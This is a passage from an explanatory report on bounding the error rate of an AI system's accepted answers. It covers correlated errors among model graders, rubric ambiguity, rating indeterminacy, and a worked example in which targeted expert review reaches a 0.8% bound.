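| Total | 25,000 | 125 | 500 |

The same verdicts can arise from two different true error rates. If the graders' mistakes are independent, the true error rate is 0.5% and each grader misses 20% of wrong answers. If the graders share a blind spot, with another 375 wrong answers that none of them can recognize, the true error rate is 2% and each grader misses 80%. Dawid and Skene's method would report 0.5% and 20% in both cases, and would fit the data perfectly.

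Adding graders allows a partial check. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) explains that three graders leave nothing to test, because there are as many unknowns as numbers. Four graders supply 15 numbers for nine unknowns, so researchers can test whether the other six fit the model. A poor fit is evidence against the assumptions, but a good fit does not establish that the graders' mistakes are independent. In the example, the test would not detect a fourth grader with the same blind spot.

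Repeated verdicts from a single grader have a similar problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) fits a model with two hidden groups to such verdicts. The smallest language model it evaluated accepted 78.6% of wrong answers on one benchmark. If every wrong answer had that same chance of being accepted, the majority of 11 verdicts would be more consistent than a single verdict, but it would accept 98% of wrong answers.

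Reliability measures from educational testing do not solve the problem either. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, calculated a standard coefficient of internal consistency and got 0.5223 for a model grader's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts. The coefficient mostly reflected the answers being graded, so it could not distinguish this grader from a perfect one.

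A small trusted sample can reveal some shared mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) recommend using one to measure both accuracy and shared errors before choosing how to combine votes. In up to 28% of their comparisons between AI systems, the better system's lead was statistically significant only if they ignored shared errors. The company should also store each grader's verdict rather than the number of votes. In the toxicity data, Chen and colleagues used measured error rates to bound the share of toxic responses. The range was 21 percentage points wide when they knew which model gave each verdict, but 38 points wide when they knew only the vote counts.

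### When the rubric has more than one reading

Two graders can also disagree without either making a mistake, if they both follow the instructions but interpret them differently. Suppose the company tells its graders to reject any answer that is "misleading". One grader rejects only false statements, while another also rejects true statements that leave out an important exception. Facts about the answer can't settle which grader is right, because they disagree about what "misleading" means.

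*NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) analyzes this problem for a program that learns from a model's labels. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of how many examples a learner needs. A label is *admissible* for an input if the model, given a fixed prompt, assigns that label at least a chosen probability, such as 20%. An input is ambiguous if two or more labels are admissible. For example, a sarcastic compliment posted online is toxic if the instructions cover personal attacks in general, but safe if they cover only literal insults.

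Suppose two readings of the instructions give different labels on a share *D* of inputs, and the learner would see the same labels whichever reading its designer intended. Anahtarci calls such supervision *target-blind*. On each disputed input, any label the learner chooses is wrong under at least one reading. Its error rates under the two readings therefore add up to at least *D*, so the larger is at least *D*/2. More training labels do not lower this bound, because they contain no information about which reading is intended. A learner that picks between the two readings by coin toss has an expected error rate of exactly *D*/2 under each, so *D*/2 is the best possible lower bound for two readings. When an input has *k* admissible labels, the unavoidable error on it is 1 − 1/*k*.

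To estimate the ambiguous share, Anahtarci ran a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, on 100 inputs and read its label probabilities directly. With one prompt for moderating comments and a threshold of 20%, 29 inputs had two admissible labels. At 90% confidence, the margin for sampling error is 12.2 percentage points. Subtracting that margin from 29% and halving the result gives a floor of 8.4%.

A paraphrase of the same prompt gave a floor of zero because the model put nearly all its probability on a single label. Two control tasks with exact rules also gave zero, as they should. The paraphrase shows that a zero can come from the model's overconfidence rather than clear instructions, and that the positive result depends on the prompt's wording. The floor also allows the intended labels to follow different readings on different inputs. Anahtarci wrote out two consistent readings and tested whether the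 result applied to them, but their labels violated the model's admissibility condition too often to tell. The 8.4% therefore describes this model with this prompt, and nobody has shown that people would find the same inputs ambiguous.

The argument about two readings applies to certification, but the factor of one half does not. A learner has to choose a label for each input and can limit its worst-case error by tossing a coin. A certificate puts an upper limit on an error rate, so it has to cover the strictest reading that might be intended. Suppose 0.4% of accepted answers are wrong under every reading and another 1.5% are wrong only under the strict one. The true error rate is then either 0.4% or 1.9%, depending on which reading is intended. The midpoint, 1.15%, is the estimate with the smallest worst-case error, but an upper bound that holds under both readings must be at least 1.9%.

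The true error rates under two readings can differ by at most the share of accepted answers on which the readings disagree. They differ by that full share if one reading is stricter in every disputed case. If just over 1% of accepted answers are ambiguous, whether the system meets a 1% target can therefore depend on the reading, however many labels the company collects. If 2% of inputs were ambiguous, Anahtarci's method would need more than 3,700 inputs to show that the ambiguous share is above zero, because its margin of error does not shrink when ambiguity is rare. An exact binomial limit would need far fewer.

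Unlike the learner in *NL-PAC*, the company can often choose the reading and write it into the rubric. Clearer instructions can help more than extra answers. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analyzed 350,000 scores that model graders gave to AI systems. Part of the uncertainty came from graders who favored different systems, and adding test questions did not reduce that part. On the same MT-Bench prompts, reaching a standard level of reliability took 18 graders with a generic rubric and three with the benchmark's own template, 1–10 scale and reference answers.

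### Answers with more than one reasonable label

Even careful experts may find that a clear rubric permits two verdicts on the same answer. Researchers call this *rating indeterminacy*. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how it affects the way companies test graders. Companies usually have each person choose a single label for an answer, combine those choices into one "gold" label, and count how often the grader matches the gold labels.

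Making people choose one label hides the difference between uncertainty and disagreement. Suppose 30% of experts mark an answer wrong. They may be convinced it is wrong while the other 70% are convinced it is correct, or all of the experts may find both labels reasonable and 30% happened to choose "wrong". Guerdan and colleagues show that recovering what people think from such data requires knowing how they choose between labels they find equally reasonable and how often they pick a label by mistake. They propose asking instead for a *response set*, which is every label the person finds reasonable.

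The choice of method affects which grader looks best. Suppose experts find both labels reasonable for 2% of the company's accepted answers and always choose "correct" when they have to pick one. A grader that always picks "wrong" for these answers appears to have a false-alarm rate of about 2%, although none of those verdicts is unreasonable. A grader that picks "correct", as the experts do, appears to make no mistakes on them. The company might then choose the second grader even if it misses more of the answers that are clearly wrong. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks. The graders selected by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

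For a certificate, response sets divide the reviewed answers into clearly correct, clearly wrong and ambiguous ones. The company can then calculate one bound that counts the ambiguous answers as correct and another that counts them as wrong. If both bounds are below 1%, the ambiguity does not affect the decision.

### Resolving an undetermined result

The company can often settle an undetermined target by having experts review the answers where the graders' verdicts leave the most doubt. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends reporting a range when a correction is not justified, and auditing a random sample of cases with known selection probabilities. The undetermined example from the start of this section had 10,000 accepted answers, ten agreed failures and 300 disagreements. Suppose experts review all 300 disagreements and find 40 wrong answers. The company counts the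 ten agreed failures as wrong without expert review.

That leaves 9,690 answers that both graders marked correct. To check for errors that both graders missed, the company has experts review a random 1,000 of these answers without seeing the graders' verdicts. The experts find no errors, so the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the share of wrong answers in this group is 0.3%, or about 29 answers.

| Group | Answers | Expert reviews | Wrong answers allowed for |
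|---|---|---|---|
| Both graders mark it wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Graders disagree | 300 | 300 | 40 |
| Both graders mark it correct | 9,690 | 1,000 | 29 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,300 | 79 |

With 95% confidence, at most 79 of the 10,000 answers (about 0.8%) are wrong. This bound assumes only that the experts' labels are correct and that their sample of agreed passes is random. It holds even if the graders' errors are correlated and no grader is always right.

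The same 1,300 reviews would be less effective on answers drawn at random from all 10,000. Suppose the 50 answers already counted as wrong really are wrong, and so are ten of the agreed passes, for a true error rate of 0.6%. A random sample of 1,300 would contain about eight errors on average, but the company could meet its target only with six or fewer, which has about a one-in-three chance of happening. With the targeted review, the company could find one error among the 1,000 sampled agreed passes and still meet the target, since the bound would be 0.96%. Its chance of meeting the target would be about 72%. This advantage disappears if shared misses are common, because the sample of agreed passes would then usually contain several errors.

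The 0.8% applies only to these 10,000 answers. To certify future answers from the same source, the company also has to allow for chance in which answers it drew. It can split the 5% risk equally between the 50 answers counted as wrong and the agreed passes, which gives upper limits of 0.66% and 0.37% respectively. The total is 1.03%, just too high for a certificate. If the experts had reviewed 1,200 agreed passes and still found no errors, the total would have been 0.97%.

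Expert review cannot settle a disagreement over the rubric unless the company first chooses a reading. Suppose a stricter reading would fail 30 of the 260 disputed answers that the experts passed and change no other verdict. The bound on the error rate for the 10,000 answers is then 0.79% under the lenient reading and 1.09% under the strict one. The company can certify the batch only under the lenient reading, and the certificate has to state that reading.
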